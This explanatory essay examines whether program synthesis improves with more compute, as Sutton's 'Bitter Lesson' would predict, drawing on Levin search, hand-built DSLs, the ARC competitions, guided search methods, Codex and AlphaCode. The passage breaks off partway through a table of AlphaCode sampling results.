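# Does searching over programs scale with compute?

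## Sutton's claim about search, and what program synthesis is

Program synthesis is the automatic search for a computer program that meets a specification, such as a few examples of what the program should do. Computer scientists have worked on it since the 1950s, and Microsoft Excel has included a modest form of it, called FlashFill, since 2013. When a user retypes one entry of a column in a new format, FlashFill finds a program that reproduces the change and applies it to the remaining rows. Longer programs are much harder to find. *Program Synthesis* (Gulwani, Polozov and Singh, 2017), a survey of the field, attributes much of the difficulty to combinatorial explosion, the exponential growth in the number of candidate programs as program size increases.

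Computing power has also grown exponentially, and AI has often advanced by using it for search. The best-known argument for expecting this to continue is Rich Sutton's short essay "The Bitter Lesson", which doesn't mention program synthesis.

### What Sutton argued

In *The Bitter Lesson*, Rich Sutton (2019) concluded from seventy years of AI research that general methods that exploit computation are ultimately the most effective, by a large margin. The underlying cause is the exponentially falling price of computation. A researcher who treats the available computation as fixed can do little to improve a system except add human knowledge. But over slightly longer than a typical research project, far more computation becomes available, and methods that can use it do better.

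Sutton breaks the historical pattern into four observations. Researchers often try to build knowledge into their systems. This always helps in the short term. In the long run it plateaus and even holds up further progress. The breakthrough eventually comes from the opposite approach, which is to scale computation through search and learning. Sutton writes that these two methods "seem to scale arbitrarily", which is a weaker claim than saying that they do.

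Sutton's two examples of search are both board games. In 1997, massive, deep search beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, to the dismay of researchers who had worked on the special structure of chess. Search succeeded in Go twenty years later, combined with a value function (an estimate of how good a position is) that the system learned by playing against itself. Sutton's other two cases, speech recognition and computer vision, are mainly about statistics and learning.

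Adding program synthesis to the list therefore requires an argument, and the chess example doesn't settle the matter. The possible continuations of a chess game also multiply exponentially, so exponential growth alone can't disqualify a method. But a chess program that runs out of time still has a move to play, and looking one move deeper usually gives it a better one. Partial progress is harder to use when searching over programs. *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (Li, Choi and colleagues, 2022) explains that changing a single character can completely alter a program's behaviour, and that it is hard to tell whether a partial or incorrect program is useful. A search may therefore go through nine tenths of the programs of a given length without finding anything useful.

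### A small synthesis problem

One task in the survey by Gulwani and colleagues consists of three input-output pairs:

| Input | Output |
|---|---|
| 123.4567 | 123.46 |
| 123.4 | 123.40 |
| 78.234 | 78.23 |

A person quickly sees that the program should print each number to two decimal places, but a synthesizer has to find this by searching through programs in some language. Suppose the language has three operations: cut a number off after *n* decimals, round it to *n* decimals, or pad it with zeros to *n* decimals, where *n* can be 0, 1, 2 or 3. That gives twelve possible steps. A small language like this, with operations people chose for one kind of task, is called a domain-specific language, or DSL.

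Program space is the set of all programs in a given language up to a given length. Here it holds twelve programs of one step, 144 of two steps and 1,728 of three. No one-step program fits the examples. For example, cutting after two decimals turns the first input into 123.45, and rounding to two decimals leaves 123.4 without its final zero. The two-step program "round to two decimals, then pad to two" reproduces all three outputs.

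The verifier is whatever tests a candidate program. Here it is the three input-output pairs. The synthesizer runs each candidate on the inputs and compares the results with the paired outputs. In other cases, the verifier may be a set of hidden tests or a function that scores each program.

The synthesizer can try the candidates in a fixed order, or it can use a guiding model, a trained model that makes the search more likely to try some programs than others. Every output in the table has two digits after the decimal point, and a model trained on many similar tasks could learn to favour *n* = 2 in such cases, which leaves three plausible steps out of twelve. A large language model that writes whole programs on request is a far more powerful guiding model. Each program it writes is a sample from program space, and it writes programs to which it assigns a high probability far more often than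 the rest. In Sutton's terms, this is learning used to help search. Guiding models also make results harder to interpret, since a system may improve because it searched more or because its model got better.

A program can also pass the verifier and still be wrong. The program "round to three decimals, round to two, pad to two" fits all three pairs in the table, but it turns 2.3349 into 2.34 instead of 2.33. With fewer examples, more wrong programs pass. If the only example is that "John Smith" should become "Smith, J.", FlashFill's program space may contain millions of programs that fit, according to Gulwani and colleagues, and most of them do not do what the user intended.

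This gives two things to measure, coverage and selection. Coverage, which papers on code generation write as pass@k, is the share of problems for which at least one of *k* sampled programs is correct. Selection means choosing which few candidates to submit when the true answer isn't available. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) call success at selection "precision". They point out that a model that gives every possible sequence of symbols some probability, however tiny, will in theory solve every problem if it can draw unlimited samples, much as monkeys at typewriters would eventually produce Shakespeare. The interesting quantity is therefore coverage at a practical budget. Even then, a correct program is of little use if it can't be identified among ten thousand wrong ones.

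### Contest problems and ARC puzzles

Much of the evidence on scaling comes from programming contests and from a set of grid puzzles called ARC-AGI.

In a typical contest, competitors get five to ten problems and about three hours. Each problem includes a statement in ordinary language, a description of the input and output, and one or more sample tests with their answers. One problem that Li and colleagues reproduce, "Backspace", gives two strings of letters. The program must decide whether typing the first string, but pressing backspace in place of some of its letters, could produce the second. In the samples, "ababa" can become "ba" but not "bb". The strings can run to 100,000 letters and the program has two seconds, so trying every combination of key presses would give correct answers but take too long. Competitors send their program to a server, which runs it on a large set of hidden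 tests and reports whether it passed them all, but not necessarily what went wrong. Incorrect submissions carry a penalty. To imitate this when testing AlphaCode, their contest system, Li and colleagues allowed ten submissions per problem, however many programs the system had sampled. The sample tests can eliminate most of the incorrect programs, but the system still has to select which ten to submit, and the solve rate under that limit can't exceed the coverage.

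An ARC-AGI-1 puzzle has only examples, with no written statement of the task. François Chollet introduced the benchmark, then called ARC, in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), and described it as, among other things, a program synthesis benchmark. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of input and output grids, typically three, and one more input grid whose output the solver must construct. The grids measure up to 30 by 30 cells, and each cell takes one of ten values, usually drawn as colours. In a toy example from ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-1 & ARC-AGI-2 Guide*, every input is a two-by-two grid with a single coloured cell, and every output is the same grid filled with that colour. Real puzzles are harder, and each follows a different rule, so in principle nobody can prepare for a particular one. An answer counts only if its size and every cell are right. The original rules allowed three tries, and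 the current limit is two (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, *ARC Prize 2025*, 2026). People find the puzzles easy, with two testers scoring 97% and 98% on the original private set.

The example pairs serve as a weak verifier, since many wrong rules can fit two or three pairs. The solver also submits only a grid, so a system can do well on ARC by predicting the output directly, without synthesizing a program. A high score is therefore evidence about program search only when program search produced it.

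### What the answer depends on

Some researchers want to build general AI around synthesized programs. Knoop and Chollet (2024), in *How to Beat ARC-AGI by Combining Deep Learning and Program Synthesis*, propose using deep learning to guide program search. *Research Agenda*, an AI safety proposal from September 2025, aims for a model of the world in symbolic code, partly because people could read and check the code. The objection is that such systems will lose to methods that scale, however unreadable those methods are. The strength of that objection depends on the answers to four questions.

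Sutton's claim is about methods that keep improving even when the available computation becomes very great, so the question for program synthesis is whether its success rate keeps rising with compute. A success rate that levels off after a thousand candidates would count against it. One that keeps rising but needs twice the compute for each further step would be harder to judge, because it does scale but may still be impractical. The question is still open for older program search, which doesn't use a language model. *Presynthesis* (2026) hypothesizes a "scaling law": given enough compute, a synthesizer should find solutions faster if it reasons with finer-grained descriptions of what programs do to their data. The paper presents its own measurements only as preliminary support.

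In the rounding language above, every extra step multiplies the number of candidate programs by twelve. Knoop and Chollet estimate that the cost of compute has fallen by a factor of a hundred per decade since 1940. At that rate, a decade of progress lets a blind search on the same budget handle programs not quite two steps longer. If a guiding model could reliably narrow the choice at each step from twelve to two, the same decade would add six or seven steps. Growth is exponential in both cases, but the length of program that search can reach depends largely on how far learning can reduce the number of choices, and on whether it can keep doing so for programs unlike those in the training data.

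A DSL encodes human knowledge. For ARC, as ARC Prize describes the approach, a designer writes operations such as rotating and mirroring a grid, and the search then combines them. Sutton's essay lists simple ways to think about space, objects and symmetries among the things that researchers should stop building in. A synthesizer can thus follow Sutton's advice by using a search that makes use of more compute, yet go against it by using a hand-built language that limits what the search can find. Moving to a general-purpose language such as Python removes that limit but makes the search space much larger. People can also build in knowledge outside the language, for instance in the rules for filtering candidates or in the instructions to a language model.

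Sutton's claim is about general methods, but program synthesis depends on having something to test candidate programs against, which limits the range of tasks it can handle. Contest organizers write hidden tests and puzzle designers supply example pairs, but most people who want software have neither. More compute lets a machine test more candidates, but it doesn't determine what the user wants. Gulwani and colleagues note that a complete formal specification often looks as complicated to the user as writing the program itself, while an informal one is highly ambiguous. They add that users often don't know everything they want until they start working with a programmer or a synthesizer.

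## Enumeration and learned guidance, up to 2021

An early theoretical result seemed to favour searching over programs. In *Universal Sequential Search Problems*, Levin (1973) considered problems whose solutions are quick to check, such as finding a mathematical proof of limited length. He stated that every such problem has an algorithm that runs as fast as any other, up to a constant factor and a comparatively small added term. He left the proof out of the two-page note.

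Computer scientists call the algorithm Levin search, or universal search. In principle it runs all possible programs in parallel, with more time for the shorter ones, until one of them prints a solution that passes the check. No computer can run infinitely many programs at once, so *Towards Practical Universal Search* (Schaul and Schmidhuber) describes a version that works in phases. In phase 10, for example, the search runs every program up to 10 bits long. A 10-bit program gets one step, a 9-bit program two steps and a 3-bit program 128 steps. If nothing passes, phase 11 doubles the number of steps for each program and adds the 11-bit programs. A program of *n* bits gets about 1/2ⁿ of the total time.

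That share also limits how long the search can take. If a program of *n* bits solves the problem, the search takes at most 2ⁿ times as long as running that program and checking its answer (Hutter, 2002, *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems*). If a 20-bit program finds the solution in a thousand steps, the search may need about a billion steps. For a 50-bit program, the factor is about 10¹⁵. Fifty bits is roughly six characters of text, and Schaul and Schmidhuber point out that for some concrete problems the fastest program is unlikely to be that short in a general-purpose language.

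The factor counts as a constant because it depends on the program, not the size of the problem. For a 50-bit sorting program, the factor would be 10¹⁵ whether the list had ten entries or ten million. Hutter warns that this way of counting can mislead badly, because even a factor as large as 10⁴² counts as a constant. Hutter's algorithm cuts the factor to five, but it adds a fixed start-up time that grows exponentially with the length of a proof that the program is correct.

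Levin search fits Sutton's description of a general method almost perfectly, because it contains no human knowledge about the problem and can use any amount of computation. According to Schaul and Schmidhuber, people haven't used it much because of its huge slowdown.

### How fast program space grows

The same growth appears in languages that people actually search. Take a language with 100 operations, and let a program be a chain in which each operation works on the result of the one before. There are 100 choices at every position. A computer that checks a million programs a second would need the following times to go through all chains of a given length:

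| Operations in the chain | Number of programs | Time to check them all |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10⁴ | 0.01 seconds |
| 4 | 10⁸ | 100 seconds |
| 6 | 10¹² | about 12 days |
| 8 | 10¹⁶ | about 317 years |

A thousand times more compute would cut the 317 years to about four months. But in a fixed amount of time, it would let the search reach programs only 1.5 operations longer, whatever length it had already reached, because each further operation multiplies the work by 100.

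Even in a smaller language, there are too many programs to check once they get longer. In *Program Synthesis Through Reinforcement Learning Guided Tree Search*, Simmons-Edler, Miltner and Seung (2018) searched for short programs in assembly, a language one level above the code a processor executes. In one setting they allowed only two kinds of instruction and four variables. Each instruction names three variables, so there are 128 possible lines. The computer above would check all 2.1 million three-line programs in about two seconds, but it would need more than 10¹⁸ years for the 4.0 × 10³¹ programs of fifteen lines.

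Blind enumeration scales with compute, but the length of the programs it can find grows only with the logarithm of the compute. To do better, researchers had to reduce the number of choices at each step or the number of steps.

### Smaller languages and merged programs

A well-designed DSL reduces both. *Search-based Program Synthesis*, by Alur, Singh and colleagues (2018), gives a simplified version of the language behind FlashFill, with operations for joining strings, extracting substrings, measuring a string's length and finding where a character occurs. To turn "Nancy FreeHafer" into "FreeHafer, N.", a program joins the text after the first space, a comma, the first letter and a full stop. The same program in assembly would need many more instructions.

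In the terms of Levin search, the designer has given short codes to the programs that are likely to be useful. Schaul and Schmidhuber propose this as the way to make universal search practical, and they describe an unavoidable trade-off between the generality of the language and the speed of the search. Reducing the slowdown requires a language that favours particular problems. In the extreme case, the language contains a single program, which solves one problem without any search because a person has already solved it.

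In a typed language, each operation declares what kind of value it accepts and what kind it returns, so a synthesizer can skip combinations that make no sense, such as taking the length of a number or sorting a single character. Suppose that only 20 of the 100 operations in the language can accept the value available at any given point. The number of eight-operation chains then falls from 10¹⁶ to about 2.6 × 10¹⁰, and the time to check them from 317 years to about seven hours. The number of chains still grows exponentially with length, but by a factor of 20 per operation instead of 100.

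Researchers got a further reduction from noticing that many programs do the same thing. Sorting a list twice gives the same result as sorting it once. Deciding whether two programs agree on every possible input is expensive, but a synthesizer needs only to know whether they agree on the inputs in the examples. If they do, it can keep one and discard the other. Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Introduction to Program Synthesis*, sets out the resulting algorithm, bottom-up enumeration, which two research groups had discovered independently in 2013:

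1. Start a list with the smallest expressions in the language, such as the input itself and a few constants.
2. Combine the expressions on the list in every way that the operations allow.
3. Run each new expression on the example inputs, and where several give identical outputs, keep only one.
4. If an expression gives the required outputs, return it. Otherwise go back to step 2.

Each discarded expression saves exponentially many later ones, Solar-Lezama explains, because the search never builds the larger programs that would have contained it.

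*Just-in-Time Learning for Bottom-Up Enumerative Synthesis* (Barke, Peleg and Polikarpova, 2020) describes a search for a program that removes angle brackets from text. The language starts with four expressions: the input, the empty string and the two brackets. One operation joins two strings, and another replaces the first occurrence of one string inside a second with a third. Applying these operations to the four expressions in every possible way gives 80 programs, which merging reduces to 15. But the next level of nesting brings 1,023 programs, and the one after that about 30 million. The program they needed uses three nested replacements, and the search had not found it after 20 minutes.

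Barke and colleagues then ordered the search by total program size instead of nesting depth. Useful programs tend to be deep but narrow, so the right one now came among roughly the first 2,000. The search found it in one second, more than a thousand times faster than before, with no extra compute. But when a third example made the task harder, the shortest solution grew from 10 elements to 19, and the improved search also reached the 20-minute limit.

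Merging also works only if an expression has the same value wherever it appears, which isn't true in a language with recursion or with variables that change as the program runs. More examples make the specification safer but leave fewer expressions that can be merged. Alur and colleagues observe that with the single input *x* = 0, the expressions *x* and 0 are interchangeable. If an input where *x* is 1 is added, the search must start again with both expressions. According to Solar-Lezama, bottom-up enumeration is also bad at finding constants, and even with very aggressive pruning it rarely gets beyond "a handful of terms".

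For some tasks, the search can also split the program itself. In one of Solar-Lezama's examples, the task is to return the smaller of two numbers. The program "first number" is right on half of the given pairs, and "second number" is right on the other half. The synthesizer can find each of these easily and then look for a condition that separates the two cases. Splitting the program replaces a product with a sum. In the language of 100 operations, two separate searches for chains of four take 2 × 10⁸ checks, plus the search for the condition, while a single search for a chain of eight takes 10¹⁶. This only works for tasks that can be divided into such cases.

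### The 2020 ARC competition

In 2020, Kaggle, a website that hosts machine-learning contests, held the first formal competition on ARC puzzles. The contest had a prize pool of $20,000 and drew 913 teams, according to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). Teams submitted code, which ran on 100 hidden tasks. Johan Sokrates Wind, who competed as "icecuber", won with a hand-built search that solved about 20% of them.

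*Neural networks for abstraction and reasoning* (2024) describes how it worked. Wind wrote 42 functions that transform a grid. Some came in several variants, such as one version of "erase this colour" for each of the ten colours, which made 142 in total. The search applied chains of up to four functions to all the example inputs and the test input together. It stored the resulting grids instead of the programs, so later steps could reuse them. Every function took a single grid as input. If Wind had allowed functions that combine arbitrary grids, the number of programs would have grown even faster than exponentially and the search could not have gone as deep.

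Four positions with 142 choices each give about 400 million chains, close to the 10⁸ of the worked example. Searching one function deeper would take 142 times the compute. If the cost of compute falls a hundredfold per decade, as Knoop and Chollet estimate, it would take nearly eleven years for the deeper search to cost what the four-function search costs today.

Much of the work was in choosing the functions. Wind first solved 200 ARC tasks by hand, according to *Graphs, Constraints, and Search for the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus* (2022). *Formal Fields* (2020) adds that Wind also spent time optimizing the C++ code to run on several processor cores and guessing which ideas the hidden tasks might contain. The winning score of 20% therefore came from both fast search and Wind's understanding of the puzzles, and the score alone can't show how much each contributed.

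There is some evidence that more search alone would have had problems. *Graphs, Constraints, and Search for the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus* reran the winning program on 31 public tasks in which objects move. The winner found programs that fitted all the examples for 21 tasks, but only 15 of these programs gave the right answer on the test grid. The examples did not rule out the other six, and a longer search has more chances to find a wrong program that fits. The winner's search was also wasteful, storing about 2.2 million distinct grids on average for each movement task it solved. The paper introduced another system, ARGA, which first describes a grid as a set of objects and their relations, then searches over operations on those. This better description greatly reduced the compute needed. Outside the movement tasks, ARGA was slightly less accurate than the winner, but it solved 17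 of 67 tasks of another type, using fewer than 5,000 search nodes per solved task on average.

*ARC Prize 2024* (2024) reports that the 2020 entries together solved 49% of the hidden tasks, counting a task as solved if any team solved it. Those teams all used some form of brute-force program search, and no deep-learning entry scored above 1%. Nearly half of the tasks therefore had a solution that search could find in at least one team's hand-built language.

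The 49% is the combined coverage of hundreds of different programs, and no single entry came near it. Kaggle let participants submit three times a day for three months against the same 100 tasks, and *Formal Fields* concludes that by the end the tasks "were not really unseen". Some of the solutions may therefore be partly due to luck or repeated tuning. A firmer figure is the 31% or so that the first-place and second-place programs reached together, according to *The ConceptARC Benchmark* (2023).

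The step from 20% to 31% came from adding a second hand-built search with different operations, so it is weaker evidence for Sutton's view than a gain from deepening the first search would have been. Later progress on ARC followed the same pattern. It was slow until 2024, and *ARC Prize 2024* attributes it mainly to improved DSLs, notably one by Michael Hodel. *The ConceptARC Benchmark* expresses doubt that this approach could reach human level, even with many more grid operations. Apart from the variety of the puzzles, one reason for doubt is how fast the search grows as functions are added. Doubling the set from 142 to 284 means a search over chains of four functions takes 16 times as much compute, so a designer who keeps adding knowledge also needs more compute to search with it.

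### Learning which programs to try

The alternative is to keep all the operations but try the likely ones first. People had tried this before with simpler statistics. DeepCoder (Balog and colleagues, 2017) was the first such system to use deep learning, according to *Scaling Neural Program Synthesis with Distribution-based Search* (Fijalkow, Lagarde and colleagues, 2021). Its language has around 40 operations on lists of whole numbers. A neural network estimates from the input-output examples how likely each operation is to appear in the program. The synthesizer then searches the programs that use only the few most likely operations. If it finds nothing, it adds the next most likely ones and searches again.

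Suppose the program is a chain of five operations, each chosen from 40. A blind search has about 100 million candidates. If all five operations are among the network's top eight, the search has about 33,000 candidates. If one of them ranks only twentieth, the search has to widen to the top twenty, which gives 3.2 million candidates. A poor prediction slows this kind of search but doesn't prevent it from finding the right program.

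The designers of such a system can create training data by generating random programs in the DSL and running them to produce examples, as Fijalkow and colleagues did for their network. The supply is unlimited, but random programs may not closely resemble the ones people want. Data from real use is scarce. Barke and colleagues note that earlier systems needed hundreds of meaningful programs for each kind of task, which are generally difficult to obtain.

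DreamCoder, by Ellis and colleagues, also changes the language. It alternates between solving tasks and looking for patterns that recur in the solutions. It adds each pattern it finds to its library as a new operation, then rewrites the old solutions to use it. *Dreaming with ARC* (Banburski, Gandhi and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a version that starts with addition and can solve multiplication tasks by adding repeatedly. Once multiplication is in the library, a short program can calculate a factorial. DreamCoder also trains a neural network to predict which operations a new task needs.

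A growing library can reduce the search by making programs shorter. Suppose a language has five operations and the solution is a chain of twelve. There are then about 244 million candidates of that length. If the library grows to ten operations and the same solution now takes only four, there are 10,000. But each new operation also adds a choice at every step, so the search shrinks only if programs become short enough to compensate.

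Banburski and colleagues tried this on 36 ARC training tasks that involve symmetry. They started with five operations: flipping a grid vertically, rotating it clockwise, laying one grid over another, stacking two grids vertically, and taking the left half of a grid. The system solved 16 tasks in the first round. In each later round it had the same amount of time plus the new operations it had found, and its score rose to 17, then 19, then 22. The new operations included flipping a grid horizontally and stacking grids side by side. The hardest tasks it solved require mirroring a grid four ways, which would take an extremely long program in the original five operations.

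The gain can't have come from more search, because the search time per round stayed the same. The system had learned operations that a designer of an ARC language would normally write by hand, so it fits Sutton's advice better than icecuber's search does. But the evidence is thin, because Banburski and colleagues picked tasks that share a theme and measured progress on the same 36 tasks the system had used to build its library. Some later ARC solvers returned to the idea of learning operations.

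They tested the neural network separately, on artificial tasks that require sorting blocks by size. With the network's guidance, search time grew far more slowly with solution length than with brute force, which didn't finish in a reasonable time for solutions of eight operations. The network was simple, with probabilities that depended only on pairs of operations.

### What an improbable program costs

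DeepCoder's network ranks operations, but a model that gives every program a probability can be more useful. Fijalkow and colleagues studied search guided by such a model and called it distribution-based search. Their network assigns a probability to each choice in the language's grammar, and a program's probability is the product of the probabilities of the choices used to build it.

Let *q* be the probability that a program drawn from the model is correct. If several different programs would do, *q* is their total. How many independent samples does it take, on average, to get a correct one? Call the answer *E*. The first sample always costs one try. With probability 1 − *q* it fails, and the search is back where it started. So *E* = 1 + (1 − *q*)*E*, which gives

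*E* = 1/*q*.

A program that the model samples with probability *q* takes 1/*q* tries to find on average, or a million tries if *q* is one in a million. The chance of finding it at least once in *k* tries is 1 − (1 − *q*)ᵏ. For small *q*, this is about 63% after 1/*q* tries and about 95% after 3/*q*.

Suppose *q* is 1/2ᵇ, where *b* is the number of bits of information that the model lacks about the solution. One chance in a million is about 20 bits. The search then takes 2ᵇ tries on average, so each doubling of the number of samples makes up for one missing bit. Each bit that the model learns doubles the probability it gives to correct programs and halves the search. Ten bits of better prediction therefore help as much as a roughly thousandfold increase in sampling. Training also takes compute, but developers do it once, whereas the extra samples have to be drawn again for every task. The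 value of *q* varies across tasks, and the spread of its values determines how fast the overall success rate rises with more samples.

Levin search is the case in which the model's only guidance is to favor short programs. It gives an *n*-bit program probability 1/2ⁿ, so the missing information equals the program's length. *Optimal Ordered Problem Solver* (Schmidhuber, 2004) describes a version in which any other probability can replace 1/2ⁿ. The idea goes back at least to the 1980s. Solomonoff's *The Application of Algorithmic Probability to Problems in Artificial Intelligence*, much of it presented at a workshop in 1984, compares the problem to a gambling house where every bet has the same prize but a different price and a different chance of winning. The gambler should start with the bets that offer the best chance per dollar. For programs, the time *t* needed to generate and test a candidate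 corresponds to the price, and the candidate's probability *q* corresponds to the chance of winning. Solomonoff's method sets a limit, tests every candidate for which *t*/*q* is below it, and doubles the limit if nothing works. The total time is less than 2*t*/*q*, where *t* and *q* are the values for the solution.

When a model guides the search, the number of samples needed to find a program depends on the probability the model gives it, and length matters only through its effect on that probability. A 50-step program needs about 190 samples if the model gives each correct step a probability of 90%, far fewer than the 100 million candidates a blind search faces for a four-step program. A four-step program can still be out of reach of a guided search if the model gives one of its steps a very low probability.

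Length still matters indirectly, because *q* is a product with one factor for each step. If the model gives the correct operation the same probability every time, the number of samples grows exponentially with length, just as before, and only the rate of growth changes:

| Probability of the correct operation at each step | Average samples for a chain of 8 | Extra operations from 1,000 times the compute |
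|---|---|---|
| 1% (blind choice among 100) | 10¹⁶ | 1.5 |
| 10% | 10⁸ | 3 |
| 50% | 256 | 10 |
| 90% | about 2 | about 66 |

The last column is the most relevant to whether program search scales. The same thousandfold increase in compute lets a blind search find programs one or two operations longer, and a well-guided search find programs dozens of operations longer. So how much extra search helps depends heavily on how good the guiding model already is.

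The table's figures hold only if the model's probabilities are sound. Fijalkow and colleagues make a similar assumption in their proofs, where the target program is drawn at random from the model. A real task may come from elsewhere, and a model that is confidently wrong is worse than none. If it gives 0.001% to an operation that the solution needs, that step multiplies the search effort by a thousand compared with a blind search over 100 operations. Solomonoff saw a related difficulty, which is that the method comes within a factor of two of the fastest possible search only if the probabilities already contain everything known about the problem. He warned against reading the theorem as a solution to most of AI.

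Sampling also wastes tries, since it may draw the same program repeatedly. Listing programs from most to least probable avoids this. Because the probabilities add up to at most one, no more than 1/*q* programs can have a probability of *q* or higher, so the list reaches any program of probability *q* within 1/*q* tries, and often much sooner. Fijalkow and colleagues show how large the difference can be when the possible programs have probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. Working down the list takes two tries on average. Independent sampling takes infinitely many on average, because a program half as likely takes twice as many tries to find, so each of the infinitely many programs adds the same amount to the average. They improve sampling by drawing each program with a probability proportional to the square root of its original one, which makes unlikely programs less rare and lowers the average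 to about 5.8 tries.

Their listing algorithm, Heap Search, also did best in their experiments. They gave each method 100 seconds and up to a million programs for each of 137 list-processing tasks from DreamCoder's collection. Heap Search solved 97 tasks. A\*, an older algorithm that goes through the same programs in the same order, solved 85. It generated about 6,000 programs a second, while Heap Search generated 39,000. Both used the same network, so Heap Search solved twelve more tasks only because it searched faster.

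In another experiment, Heap Search stayed the same but needed much less time to solve the tasks as the network's training went on, as 1/*q* predicts. However, the network was learning from solutions to the same tasks used to time the search. The experiment confirms that good predictions make search fast, but it doesn't show how good the predictions would be on unfamiliar tasks.

Fijalkow and colleagues divided the program space into pieces of nearly equal probability and gave one to each processor, so that no two processors would try the same program. When they went from two processors to six, square-root sampling generated 2.8 times as many programs and Heap Search 7.6 times as many, partly because each processor had a smaller piece to list. This kind of search can thus use more compute with almost no loss of efficiency, but it is limited because each doubling achieves little when the model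 is poor.

The rule of 1/*q* tries assumes that the model stays the same throughout the search. A synthesizer can do better if it learns from failed programs. Probe, built by Barke and colleagues, looks for programs that satisfy some of the examples but not all. In one task, the program must return the first or second of two dates, depending on a number. Probe quickly finds a short program that handles only the first date, raises the probability of the operations in it, and finds the full solution in 34 seconds. The other synthesizers they tried found nothing comparable in ten minutes. Probe solved 91 of 140 tasks, while the same kind of search without guidance solved 44. CVC4, which won the field's 2019 competition, solved more tasks than Probe, but its programs were nine times as long on average. Where Barke and colleagues could test CVC4's programs on new data, they were right only 68%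 of the time.

A search can use partial progress, at least when the verifier gives partial credit. Simmons-Edler and colleagues relied on partial credit in their assembly language, where they could measure how far a program's output was from the target number. Their guided search solved up to nine times as many tasks as plain enumeration within a limit of 20,000 programs. They acknowledge that the method needs a score that improves on the way to the solution, and that it is easy to construct scores that don't.

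Most of these systems needed a small language in which the search could assign probabilities to individual choices and keep track of what it had tried. Fijalkow and colleagues point out that their algorithms don't straightforwardly extend to neural networks that write a program one piece at a time, with each piece depending on everything before it. Large language models, which work this way, can write in Python or C++ without a hand-built DSL, but searching with them usually means drawing samples.

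## A million programs per problem in coding contests, 2021 to 2023

In 2021, two groups of researchers measured how well such sampling worked in Python. They had a language model generate many programs from a short description of a function, then ran each program against a few tests.

*Program Synthesis with Large Language Models* (Austin, Odena and colleagues, 2021) used tasks for entry-level programmers, such as checking whether a number is one less than twice its reverse. The typical reference solution had five lines. The largest model had 137 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. With a single attempt per task, it would have solved about 17% of the tasks on average. With 80 attempts per task, it solved 59.6%. Many of the solved tasks had only one or two correct programs among the 80.

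*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) introduced Codex, an OpenAI model with 12 billion parameters trained on 159 gigabytes of Python code. Codex solved 28.8% of 164 hand-written problems with one sample per problem and 70.2% with a hundred. *A Survey of Large Language Models for Code* (2023) lists 46.8% for ten samples. GPT-3, a general language model without this extra training, solved none of the problems.

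Sampling helped much more on some problems than on others. Chen and colleagues give three example problems on which Codex's chance of writing a correct program was 90%, 17% and 0.5%. By the 1/*q* rule, solving them takes about one, six and 200 samples on average. Ten samples almost certainly solve the first problem and have an 84% chance of solving the second. Even a hundred samples have only a 39% chance of solving the third.

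Extra samples help only if they differ. Both groups controlled this with the temperature, which sets how random a model's output is. At a low temperature the model mostly repeats one high-probability answer, which is best when there is only one attempt. For a smaller Codex model, Chen and colleagues found that the best temperature rose from 0.2 for one sample to 0.8 for a hundred. Austin and colleagues also tried beam search, which builds several programs in parallel and keeps the most probable ones at each step. It is the closest practical equivalent to listing programs from most to least probable, which had worked well in small languages. Beam search did worse than sampling at every temperature they tried, often because it repeated the same lines endlessly.

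The high scores also depended on having tests to pick out the correct program. A version of Codex with further training on self-contained functions solved 37.7% of the problems with one sample and 77.5% when the tests could pick from a hundred. When Chen and colleagues instead picked the sample to which the model gave the highest average probability, without running the tests, the score was 44.5%, a gain of about 7 points over one sample instead of 40.

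On short problems with a good verifier, more samples could to some extent make up for a smaller model. According to the survey, a Codex model with 300 million parameters solved 36.3% of the problems with a hundred samples. The compute needed per sample is roughly proportional to the number of parameters, so those hundred samples took about as much compute as two or three from the 12-billion-parameter model. The larger model would probably have scored about the same with two or three samples, since it scored 28.8% with one and 46.8% with ten.

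### From a million programs to ten submissions

Contest problems are much harder than the Codex problems. Li and colleagues report that the typical solution and the typical description are both about four times as long, and the description doesn't say what method to use. Codex solved 0.02% of the competition-level problems in another collection with one sample and 3.2% with a thousand.

DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, announced AlphaCode on 2 February 2022 in *Competitive programming with AlphaCode*. It samples far more programs than Codex does, but most of its training helps narrow the search.

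In the first stage, pre-training, the model learns to predict code by training on 715 gigabytes of public programs in twelve languages. This teaches it what programs look like in general, but it can still solve very few contest problems.

In the second stage, fine-tuning, the model trains on about 13,000 past contest problems with hundreds of human submissions for each, many of them wrong. Li and colleagues labelled each submission as correct or incorrect so that they could later ask the model for a correct solution. Ordinary training penalizes a model for neglecting any of the human solutions, even though one working solution is enough, so they changed the training objective to let the model concentrate on the kinds of solution to which it already assigns high probability. All the training data predates the evaluation problems, so the model can't have seen the answers.

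In the third stage, the system samples up to a million programs per problem. To vary them, it writes half in Python and half in C++, and adds a random difficulty rating and random topic tags, such as "greedy" or "number theory", to each request. On one problem about prime numbers, the tag "number theory" gave 29 correct programs and "brute force" gave 9, out of about 2,000 samples each. The right tags for a new problem are unknown, but choosing tags at random for each sample worked slightly better than always supplying the true ones, because it made the programs more varied.

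Next, the system runs every program on the sample tests in the problem statement and discards those that fail, which is more than 99% of them. For the largest model, with 41 billion parameters, an average of 0.73% passed, or about 7,300 out of a million. For about 8% of the problems, none of the million programs passed.

AlphaCode still has to choose ten programs out of thousands. Many of these differ in their text but do the same thing, so choosing at random would waste submissions. A second model therefore generates more test inputs, whose correct outputs are unknown and aren't needed. The system runs all the remaining programs on these inputs, groups the programs that give identical outputs, and submits one program from each of the ten largest groups. Li and colleagues suggest that this works because programs can be wrong in many ways, while correct ones tend to give the same outputs.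 Bottom-up enumeration also merges programs that behave alike, but to save search time rather than submissions.

They entered the system in simulations of ten recent contests on Codeforces, a large competition website. On average it ranked in the top 54.3% of participants, about the level of the median competitor, and used 2.4 submissions on each problem it solved. When they lifted the limit of ten submissions per problem, its average ranking improved to the top 48.8%, but it needed 28.8 submissions per solved problem.

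### What each tenfold increase in samples bought

To measure the effect of sampling, Li and colleagues used a separate validation set of 117 problems. The 41-billion-parameter model with clustering, always limited to ten submissions, scored as follows:

| Samples per problem | Problems solved | Approximate number out of 117 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 21.0% | 25 |
| 10,000 | 26.2% | 31 |
| 100,000 | 31.8% | 37 |
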